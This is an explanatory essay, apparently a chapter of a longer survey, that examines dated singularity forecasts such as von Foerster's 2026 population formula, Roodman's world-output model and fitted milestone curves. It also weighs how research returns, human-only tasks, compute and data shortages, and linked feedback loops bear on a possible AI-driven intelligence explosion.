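Some measures of ability can reach infinity without anything physical becoming infinite. Ord's example is the average time a system works between failures. Suppose that an AI system fails once in every ten hours of work, and that its failure rate then falls by the same amount each month until it reaches zero after ten months. After m months, the average time between failures is 100/(10 − m) hours:

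| Months | Failures per 1,000 hours | Average hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 20 |
| 9 | 10 | 100 |
| 9.9 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0 | no finite value |

The failure rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at ten months, so the time between failures follows a hyperbola with a singularity at that point. At the singularity, the system has become perfectly reliable. Few systems achieve this, but perfect reliability at a limited set of tasks does not require infinite memory, speed or energy.

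Ord uses a distinction from physics to describe such cases. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a mathematical singularity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a coordinate singularity, which came from the coordinates he had used and disappears in a different set. No change of coordinates removes the singularity at the centre of the black hole, which Ord calls an essential singularity.

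Hutter's example for AI is a chess program whose skill rises steadily from 0 towards perfect play at 1. If its skill is I, the rescaled measure 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity as the program approaches perfection. Hutter thought the original scale was more sensible, because a program at 0.999 is only slightly worse than a perfect one.

Changing the scale does not always remove a singularity. If a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm, only more slowly. The singularity disappears only on a scale that compresses the infinite range into a finite one. For example, as the time between failures goes to infinity, the failure rate falls to zero. Forecasters who see a measure going to infinity should therefore check whether another reasonable measure of the same ability stays finite.

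If a measure of this type became infinite, that would be poor evidence of a runaway. Ord points out that the time between failures is a duration, not a speed, so increasing it is unlikely to shorten the generation time much. The same applies to the time horizon, which could become infinite for one set of tasks while the system still lacked other important abilities. Even unlimited effective compute might not help much in fields where nobody can reliably score the results.

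A singularity can also occur when the growth rate becomes infinite but the size stays finite. Johansen and Sornette give the equation p = e^(tp), in which p is the size of a population, not the feedback exponent. The population starts at 1 and reaches only 2.72 when t is about 0.37, but at that moment its growth rate becomes infinite. Since the population never triples, a limit on size does not rule this out, but a limit on speed does. For AI, a minimum generation time would have the same effect as a limit on speed.

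### What the objection defeats

The objection rules out any forecast that memory, computing speed or economic output will become infinite. A calculated singularity therefore cannot be the date when infinite progress arrives, although it may still be a good estimate of when growth will be fastest. The objection is weaker against forecasts of infinite knowledge or cultural value. Sandberg notes that these may not need resources in the same way, though the Bekenstein bound still prevents anyone from storing an infinite amount of information.

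A finite limit on intelligence does not refute Good's hypothesis, because machines could still leave human intelligence far behind if the limit were far above the human level. Hutter believed that physics would probably prevent a strict mathematical singularity, but he thought computers were so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would be a reasonable approximation to one. A critic of the intelligence explosion therefore needs evidence that the limit is low, which physics does not provide. Supporters still have to show that intelligence can increase much further, because room for more computation does not prove it.

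The human-pace definition can be met with an even lower ceiling. With the gradual brake, the fastest growth rate, in per cent a year, is 6.25 times the ceiling, measured as a multiple of the starting level. If people can cope with growth of up to 100 per cent a year, they fall behind whenever the ceiling is more than 16 times the starting level.

A ceiling would also end the acceleration. Laws, schools and professions would have time to adjust, so people might regain their ability to adapt within a generation or two. But they might never regain their understanding if the machines' abilities had levelled off far above their own.

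## What became of dates calculated from past growth?

The best-known date calculated from past growth was Friday 13 November 2026, when a formula published in 1960 gives an infinite world population. About 8.3 billion people were alive that day. Later calculations, based on world output or on milestones in the history of life, mostly put the singularity between 2027 and 2060.

### The population formula

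Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Written as a power law, the curve has a feedback exponent of about 2.01, so the growth rate rises almost in proportion to the population. The estimates typically differ from the curve by about 7 per cent.

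On this curve, the population's doubling time is always about half the time left before the singularity. It was 34 years in 1960. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that it would have been five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. One day before the singularity, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, with roughly two square metres of land each. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

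Models of animal populations usually assume that growth slows as numbers rise, because the animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions against the hazards of nature, and a larger coalition may protect its members better. Economists later proposed a more specific mechanism for this feedback, in which more people produce more inventions, and the inventions allow the population to grow further.

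The paper tested the formula by calculating how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population figures of their own time. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The paper also extended the curve backwards, which gave a population of 200,000 a million years ago and a single "Adam" 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

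### How far was the date a joke?

The choice of 13 November was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper gives the date as 2026.87, with a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. Even without that margin, the figure could not identify a single day, because a hundredth of a year is more than three and a half days.

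It is harder to say how seriously von Foerster meant the rest. The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026). Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, never revealed how serious he was. He defended the article in earnest against its critics, and once wrote a withering reply to a letter before learning that the letter was a joke. He never wrote about human population again.

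In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing von Foerster's paper with him. By Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that can adapt, and to persuade people to limit population growth before finite resources forced a limit. Von Foerster's paper supports this reading, since it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady by reducing the average family to just over two children. The data and the curve were genuine, but the infinite population was a warning about what would happen if nobody changed course.

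### How long the formula worked

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

For its first three decades, the formula underestimated the population. Its estimate overtook the actual figure in about 1993, and MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to fail around then. By 2020 the estimate was more than three times the actual figure.

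The formula requires the growth rate to keep rising, but the rate had peaked much earlier, in about 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette. From 1975 to 2000 the actual population grew by about 1.6 per cent a year, compared with 2.6 per cent in the formula. Comparing only the totals would not have revealed the problem in 1993, more than twenty years after the peak, because they still matched almost perfectly. The population had earlier exceeded the formula's total, and its slower growth had since closed the gap.

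### Why the loop broke

People had fewer children as they became richer. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, cites United Nations figures showing that births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. One explanation he discusses is that better technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. Extra output had supported population growth in the old loop, but more of it now raised incomes instead.

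Von Foerster and his colleagues had said the birth rate would have to fall by about half. Births per woman did fall by about half, without any central peoplo-stat. The population still grew, partly because so many people were young and because people lived longer. But DeGeurin (2026) reports in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that the worry in many countries has since changed from overpopulation to falling birth rates.

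The curve would have failed soon afterwards even if nobody had wanted smaller families. Even with no deaths, a population with 50 births a year for every 1,000 people, close to the highest rates on record, would grow by only 5 per cent a year. The growth rate given by the formula passes that level in early 2007. A newborn also needs about twenty years to become a parent or an inventor.

### Kremer's million years

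The economist Michael Kremer turned the loop into a standard economic model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which combined two assumptions. The first is that ideas are "nonrival", meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once, so a larger population benefits from more inventors without having to divide up their inventions. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that population rises until technology can support no more people.

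The simplest version takes three steps:

1. Let output be AN^α, where A is technology, N is population and α is between 0 and 1. Because land is limited, doubling the population less than doubles output.
2. If population always grows until output per person is down to subsistence level, N^(1 − α) is proportional to A. The growth rate of N is then 1/(1 − α) times the growth rate of A.
3. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, A grows at a rate gN, where g is a constant. Population therefore grows at a rate of gN/(1 − α).

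The growth rate is proportional to the population, so the feedback exponent is 2, almost exactly the value that von Foerster and his colleagues found by fitting a curve. The assumption that failed is in the second step of the derivation, which requires people to turn every gain in output into more children.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates covering a million years. Roodman reports that Kremer obtained an exponent of about 2.2 using the figures up to 1960. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another before European voyages, such as those of the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on the shape of one long curve. But there are only a few such societies, and the larger ones also had more land and more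 kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

### Dates from the world economy

Johansen and Sornette fitted both population and economic output, and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. They expected a change in the pattern of growth rather than an infinite economy, and thought the change had begun by 1970. The slower growth since then therefore does not contradict them, and it is hard to say what evidence would.

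Roodman's calculation is the most careful of the group. He wanted to know what one would predict from past growth if one ignored everything else economists know about the present. He measured growth by gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and used a power law with a small term for decay. He also added random shocks at every moment, so that a plague or a drought could delay growth for centuries. In his model, actual history is one of many paths the economy could have taken.

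His preferred version starts in 10,000 BCE and gives a feedback exponent of 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. Starting from the output of 2019, half the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047. The standard error of that date is eight years, but it does not include the risk that the model is wrong. The date also changes with the data:

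| Data used | Median date of the singularity |
|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, with older figures lowered | 2050 |
| The same, with older figures raised | 2043 |
| World output over a million years, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| World output over a million years, ten-yearly figures after 1950 | 2041 |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
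| The economist Bradford De Long's figures, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

One of these dates has already passed. The change from 2031 to 2047 is more revealing, because nineteen more years of data moved the singularity sixteen years further away. Without the random shocks, a curve with an exponent of 1.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies that output was growing at about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. Actual output grew by an average of 3.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling in that time.

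Roodman himself points out that his model underestimates growth in the nineteenth century and increasingly overestimates it after 1960. When he applied the same method to output per person, the typical path became infinite before 6600 BCE. In his preferred model, the chance that world output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. This figure mainly shows that a probability calculated within a model is little evidence of whether the model is right.

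Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, but he suggests it could still increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. His weaker conclusion, which is reasonable but gives no date, is that the world economy may be less stable than it appears from two centuries of fairly steady growth.

### Milestones from the first stars to the internet

Kurzweil used a list of 27 milestones that Modis had compiled, from the first stars to the internet. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, divided one by the number of years between each milestone and the next to get a rate of milestones per year. He found that the rate follows a hyperbola, although Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential. The best fit is 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the year.

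Korotayev then did the same with a list that the physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently from entirely different sources. This time the constant was 1.886 and the date 2027. Each curve accounts for about 99.9 per cent of the variation in its list. Korotayev took the agreement between the two curves, and their agreement with the population formula, as evidence of a regularity that covers billions of years. He read the date as an inflexion point after which development would slow down, rather than as the start of a runaway.

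The way people choose milestones could produce the same result. Suppose a historian in 1500 lists events from 4,000, 2,000, 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years earlier. Each event is half as long ago as the one before, so the rate at an event x years before 1500 is exactly 2/x, and the formula has its singularity in 1500. Anyone who remembers the recent past in more detail than the distant past will tend to make a similar list, whatever the year. Both of Korotayev's constants are close to 2, and several early entries on Modis's list are 4 billion, 2 billion, 1 billion, 430 million and 210 million years old.

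The near-perfect fits are less impressive than they look. The gap between two milestones cannot be longer than the time from the first to the present, so every point must lie above a certain line. Because the rates span about eight orders of magnitude, a curve can also miss individual points by a large factor and still account for nearly all the variation.

Modis had to decide what counted as a milestone. His list includes the first orangutan, and it treats the discovery of DNA's structure, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik as one event. Splitting that entry into six would greatly increase the rate of milestones in the twentieth century. Two compilers using different sources can both list recent events more densely than older ones, so their agreement is weak evidence for a law of history.

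### Guesses about the ancient world

Population estimates are better than lists of milestones, but the oldest are largely guesswork. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book. Different scholars' estimates often agree, but Roodman notes that many scholars copied or adjusted one another's numbers. He also found an apparent error in one estimate of the early human population, whose stated area and population density multiply to about 9.7 million people instead of the published half a million.

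A 50 per cent error in one population estimate can turn a rising growth rate into a falling one. One common set of estimates gives a world population of 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, annual growth rises from 0.037 per cent in the first period to 0.061 per cent in the second. If the true population in the year 1 was 255 million, annual growth fell from 0.042 to 0.034 per cent. A database that Roodman used gives an uncertainty of 75 per cent either way for that year.

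Roodman tested the effect of such errors by raising or lowering all the older figures, with the largest changes to the oldest, and the date moved by only three or four years. The date therefore depends mostly on modern data. The test does not show that growth accelerated smoothly in ancient times, because errors that vary between periods could create or hide an acceleration.

### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

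Garfinkel accepted that growth accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. He thought a one-off jump in the growth rate fit the evidence at least as well.

Hanson had developed a model of this type in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). It covers two million years and treats world output as a sum of exponentials with different growth rates, in which the faster ones start out far too small to notice. For example, if a quantity of 1,000 doubles every thousand years and a quantity of 1 doubles every hundred, the second overtakes the first after about 1,100 years. The growth rate of their total rises tenfold, then levels off because there is no faster component. Hunting, farming and industry correspond to eras in which different components dominate. An observer could see growth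 speed up throughout history even though each component grew at a constant rate.

Hanson, who models past growth as a sum of exponentials, suggested from the speed-ups between past eras that a new era could have a doubling time measured in days. Roodman adds that a continuing series of such revolutions would lead to a singularity, since each era would be so much shorter than the last. But Hanson's forecast extrapolates from very few transitions, and his model does not guarantee another.

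Christiano defended the smooth curve in a long comment on Garfinkel's post. He agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to show an acceleration, but objected that a model with three exponentials has more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola with random shocks, so people should prefer it only if it fits much better. He also argued that three exponentials fit badly after 1500, the period for which Garfinkel considers the data most reliable.

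Christiano's point about adjustable numbers is sound, but the ancient figures are too poor for it to settle the matter. He conceded that farming could have caused a real jump, as farmed food overtook foraged food. Both readings have trouble explaining the slower growth of recent decades. The post *A note on historical economic growth*, by a writer who had relied on the feedback loop, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit to accelerating growth. That seems fair for the record as a whole, although the acceleration after 1500 is much better established than anything earlier.

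AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds, much as Kremer did, that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy and the population. It uses De Long's figures, which draw on Kremer's population estimates, so it does not independently confirm his result.

### A Tuesday in 2034

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026), a half-joking calculation from February 2026, shows how curve-fitting can manufacture a date. It fits the hyperbola k/(T − t) + c, where T is the date of the singularity, to each of five measures of AI progress: scores on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

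When Pedersen fitted all five measures together, the best date was always the latest one the search allowed. A hyperbola with a very distant singularity is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. Pedersen therefore used only measures that fitted best at some finite date. Only the number of papers qualified, and from it Pedersen calculated a date, a Tuesday in 2034, with a countdown precise to the millisecond.

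This rule excludes every measure that yields no date, so it can produce a date or no result, but never evidence against a singularity. The share of AI-written code had only two data points, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit those perfectly whatever date is chosen. When a reader found three wrong test scores, Pedersen corrected them, but the date did not change because it did not depend on the test scores.

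Pedersen joked that machines were improving at a constant rate while people got excited about them at an accelerating one. The data do not establish that machines were improving at a constant rate. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they could not follow a hyperbola for long. Pedersen also took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth.

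### Could AI repair the loop?

The failure of the population date does not rule out runaway growth in the future if AI can make the number of researchers grow with wealth. Industrial machines let people buy physical work, but inventing still required human minds, and richer societies did not have children in proportion to their wealth. If AI systems can do research, money can buy researchers, as Solomonoff proposed in 1985. More output would then pay for more AI researchers, whose discoveries would raise output again.

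The timing gives this argument some support, because population growth and world economic growth stopped accelerating at about the same time. But the feedback between population and invention may never have been as strong as the argument requires. Roodman notes that output per person in the United States has grown by a fairly steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. World population growth was speeding up for most of that time. If more people reliably meant faster invention, growth in a leading economy should have accelerated too. Roodman knows of no simple theory that explains why it did not.

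The argument also holds only if AI replaces human researchers, not if it merely helps them. If people must still do some essential part of research, their number will continue to limit the loop. We cannot tell from population history whether AI will be able to do that part. An AI loop also does not depend on that history, since better software could increase the supply of research labour even if ancient growth came in a few separate jumps.

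An AI loop could run much faster than the human one, even with a minimum generation time. Raising and training a human researcher takes more than twenty years, while copying a program takes very little time if a computer is free to run it.

Restarting the loop would not restore the old dates. In a power law with exponent p, the time left before the singularity is 1/((p − 1)g), where g is the current growth rate. If AI restarted the loop with Roodman's exponent of 1.55 while the economy was growing by 3 per cent a year, the singularity would be about 61 years away. If AI had first raised growth to 10 per cent, it would be about 18 years away. Both figures use an exponent from an economy of human inventors. An economy of AI researchers could have a higher exponent, or one below 1, in which case there would be no singularity.

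## Do harder ideas and scarce resources stop the feedback?

Rising difficulty and scarce resources could prevent a literal runaway, but they might not prevent a large temporary acceleration. Most published estimates of the returns to research (r) for AI software are slightly above 1, the level above which progress speeds itself up, but their margins of error usually extend below 1. Shortages of human labour or computing power could cap the acceleration, though perhaps only after research had become many times faster.

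### Ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that steady progress in several fields had required more and more research. Their best-known example is Moore's law, which by the 2010s took more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the early 1970s.

AI research has used up some easy gains, because researchers can make the discoveries behind them only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on.

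An intelligence explosion requires fast growth over a long period. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the fall in research productivity found by Bloom and his colleagues is a reason to expect growth to slow instead.

However, a runaway is still possible if AI research labour grows faster than ideas get harder to find. The chip industry, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, met that condition comfortably. Its research effort rose 18-fold over about four decades, doubling roughly every ten years, while chip density doubled about every two. Each doubling of research thus came with about five doublings of density, so r was about 5. If each doubling of density had also doubled the number of chip designers, the result would have been a runaway.

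That figure is too high for a loop in which only labour grows. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured research by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Even so, rising difficulty alone does not rule out a literal runaway or a temporary acceleration.

### What are the returns to research in AI software?

When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that the research staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold a year and the efficiency of AI software about 2.5-fold. These nearly equal rates give an r of only 1.07.

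Much of the debate starts from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, which estimates the returns to software research at 0.83 for computer chess. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the paper's results across several kinds of software at about 1.25. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the paper as the most detailed study of these returns then available, and concludes that hyperbolic growth in software is plausible but not established.

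Eth and Davidson collected estimates for five fields from the research group Epoch AI and judged that r was probably above 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden based their central estimate of 1.2 on computer vision. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill produced the highest estimate for language models, but warned that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise.

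| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI | Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 | not given |
| Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI | Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI | Solving logic problems | 3.5 | not given |
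| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The three estimates for computer vision agree well, but they cover only one field, and not the one most likely to produce an AI researcher. Eth and Davidson consider the fields other than vision less relevant to leading AI systems.

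Most of the estimates also track how efficiently computing power is used to train a system to a given standard, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how much computing power it takes to run one. Tadepalli relies mainly on a measure of running costs, based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. That measure alone would make r about 1.36. Because it covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli averaged it with three estimates based on training, which brought r down to 1.07.

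Chan and colleagues list further sources of error in both directions. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training, which could make them too low. Ho and Whitfill counted as researchers everyone who published papers in each field. This misses people in neighbouring fields who contributed, and biases the estimate of r if their numbers grew at a different rate.

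Because of these problems, nobody can say with confidence whether r is above 1, or whether diminishing returns would prevent a runaway. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach a high level of general ability.

### How fast would progress accelerate?

If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. That alone doesn't determine how much less, or how long the pattern will continue. If researchers do not hinder one another's work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

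Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and guessed that full automation would cut the doubling time to a month or two. The table assumes one month for the first doubling, constant computing power and no minimum generation time.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Gain in efficiency after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 46-fold |
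| 0.83 | 15% longer | 160-fold |
| 1 | the same | 4,096-fold |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | about 110,000-fold |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | singularity after 9.2 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | singularity after 5.6 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | singularity after 2.7 months |

Even when r is 0.7, the first year brings almost three years of progress at the 2025 pace. In the second year, efficiency rises only fourfold, which is the 2025 pace again. Diminishing returns this strong rule out a literal runaway but still allow a large temporary acceleration, because automation itself gives research a sudden boost.

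Crossing the threshold also makes little difference at first. At an r of 1.07, efficiency has to double about 15 times, a gain of more than 30,000-fold, before the pace of progress doubles.

The speed depends on more than r. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculated takes about 17 months with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields. This λ is above Jones's limit of 1, so doubling researchers would more than double progress. If λ were 0.7 and r stayed the same, the speed-up would take about 32 months.

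Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits. The estimates of r come from past research, and none of them shows how many more doublings are possible before that happens.

### Tasks that only people can do

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two kinds of growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). A Type I explosion is super-exponential growth that stays finite at every date, such as double exponential growth. A Type II explosion is a finite-time singularity. According to Tadepalli, they emphasised that explosive growth requires full automation, because a few tasks that machines cannot do may be enough to prevent it.

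Suppose a research project consists of ten essential tasks of equal length. If AI does nine of them instantly and people can move to the tenth, research becomes ten times faster. Getting better at those nine tasks cannot speed it up further, because the tenth now takes all the time. Economists call this the Baumol effect. As some tasks become cheaper, the tasks that do not improve account for a growing share of the total cost.

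The cap is higher if extra work on one task can partly make up for less work on another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 if no such trade is possible. In Tadepalli's model, if people must do a share h of the tasks, research can become at most (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)) times as fast as with people alone, however good AI is at the rest:

| Share of tasks that only people can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
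|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times | about 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times | about 134,000 times |

If ideas keep getting harder to find, any fixed share of human-only tasks therefore rules out a literal runaway in this model. Growth can still accelerate greatly for a time, unless that share is large and substitution is difficult. Tadepalli takes a central value of 0.61 for σ from *GATE* but allows values from 0 to 0.83.

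The share of tasks left to humans could also keep shrinking. Tadepalli shows that growth in the model can then run away without ever reaching full automation, if two conditions hold. AI must become more efficient at the tasks it already does, which requires an ordinary r above 1. It must also learn the remaining human tasks fast enough that a similar ratio, the capability returns, exceeds 1.

This separates the quality of AI researchers from their number. In the usual models, enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

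Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated the capability returns indirectly, by combining the growth of AI's time horizon with the times people took to complete 96 tasks, mostly in software and research. If the mix of AI research tasks is similar to this set, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The estimated capability returns are 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

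Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs. Tadepalli stresses that this is the share of cases drawn from a range of published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving. Both conditions held in 85 per cent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

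Tadepalli concludes that efficiency is a likelier obstacle than human-only tasks. This conclusion depends heavily on assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. Some tasks that take a person little time may still be hard to automate, such as deciding which of several experiments is worth running. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow research, so the objection from human-only tasks remains open.

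### Computing power and data

AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and about 10 per cent for final training runs. If a million AI researchers had to share the computers that now serve a few thousand people, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

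Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. They fitted two versions of a standard economic formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers. In the baseline version, labour and computing power are substitutes, so a company can make up for too few computers with more researchers. The other version accounts for the growing size of leading models. In that version, labour and computing power are complements, so extra researchers are of little use without extra computers.

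The versions differ over whether experiments must grow along with the models. Suppose a company has enough computing power for ten experiments the size of its largest training run. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twenty experiments of the old size. But it will probably use the better software to train a model that would once have needed twice the computing power. If only experiments on that new scale are informative, it can still run only ten.

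Chan and colleagues conclude from these limited data that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow with the largest models. They say it is unclear whether experiments have to do so. Small experiments sometimes mislead, but researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might find better ways to make such predictions.

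Software progress may still speed up greatly where computing power is an essential complement to research labour. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a common version of the bottleneck argument, in which a parameter ρ measures how easily labour and computing power replace each other. With ρ at −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30.

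In the formula behind this cap, if labour and computing power have equal weights and computing power stays constant, unlimited labour makes research 2^(−1/ρ) times as fast. That is 1,024 times for a ρ of −0.1, 32 times for −0.2 and 4 times for −0.5. A cap of 30 would rule out a literal runaway but still allow a decade of software progress in four months. Epoch AI, which Forethought quotes, knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research.

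A shortage of computing power for training could be a more serious obstacle, because some algorithms are much better than their predecessors only on large computers. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's ability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where T is the computing power used for training and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. If this were roughly true, r could stay above 1 for algorithms while the abilities of AI systems levelled off.

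Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers have partly avoided the problem in mathematics and programming, where a model can learn from its own attempts because a computer can check them. AI research offers similar feedback, since an AI system can change a program and measure whether it runs faster. In biology, getting feedback often requires slow and expensive experiments.

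A shortage of data is therefore more likely to narrow an acceleration than to prevent it. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will advance rapidly at improving algorithms and at other easily checked work, but more slowly elsewhere. That would satisfy the equations for runaway growth in algorithmic efficiency without producing the machine in Good's argument, which surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities.

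### Several loops at once

Better AI earns money, which can buy more chips and data. The objections from scarce computing power and data leave out this effect of progress on supply. In work by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek on linked research fields, several feedback loops can together produce explosive growth even if each is too weak to do so alone.

Cunningham and colleagues apply that work to AI companies. Their condition adds together the strengths of three kinds of loop:

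- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
- More capable AI raises income, which pays for more training computers and data, and these make AI more capable.
- More capable AI raises income, which pays for more computers for research, and these help to find better algorithms.

Growth accelerates without outside help if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1, as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 do. The second loop could work even without better algorithms. "Income" can mean the output of the whole economy or the revenue of a single company, and the paper describes the company version as obviously already operating.

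Separate laboratories can reinforce one another in a similar way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a model in which laboratories can pass the threshold together, even if none would pass it alone, when ideas spread between them. Suppose that each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to further improvements worth 70 per cent as much there and 40 per cent as much at the other. Each laboratory's own loop would die out, but together the two would produce 1.1 units of new improvement for every unit they start with.

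These models weaken the objection that a single shortage would stop the feedback, but they do not show that the loops are strong in practice. If the loop through the whole economy were already strong, economic statistics should show it. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He argued that the outcome depended mainly on how easily information could replace conventional inputs such as labour. If the replacement were very easy, the signs would include accelerating productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. He concluded from his tests that a singularity was not near.

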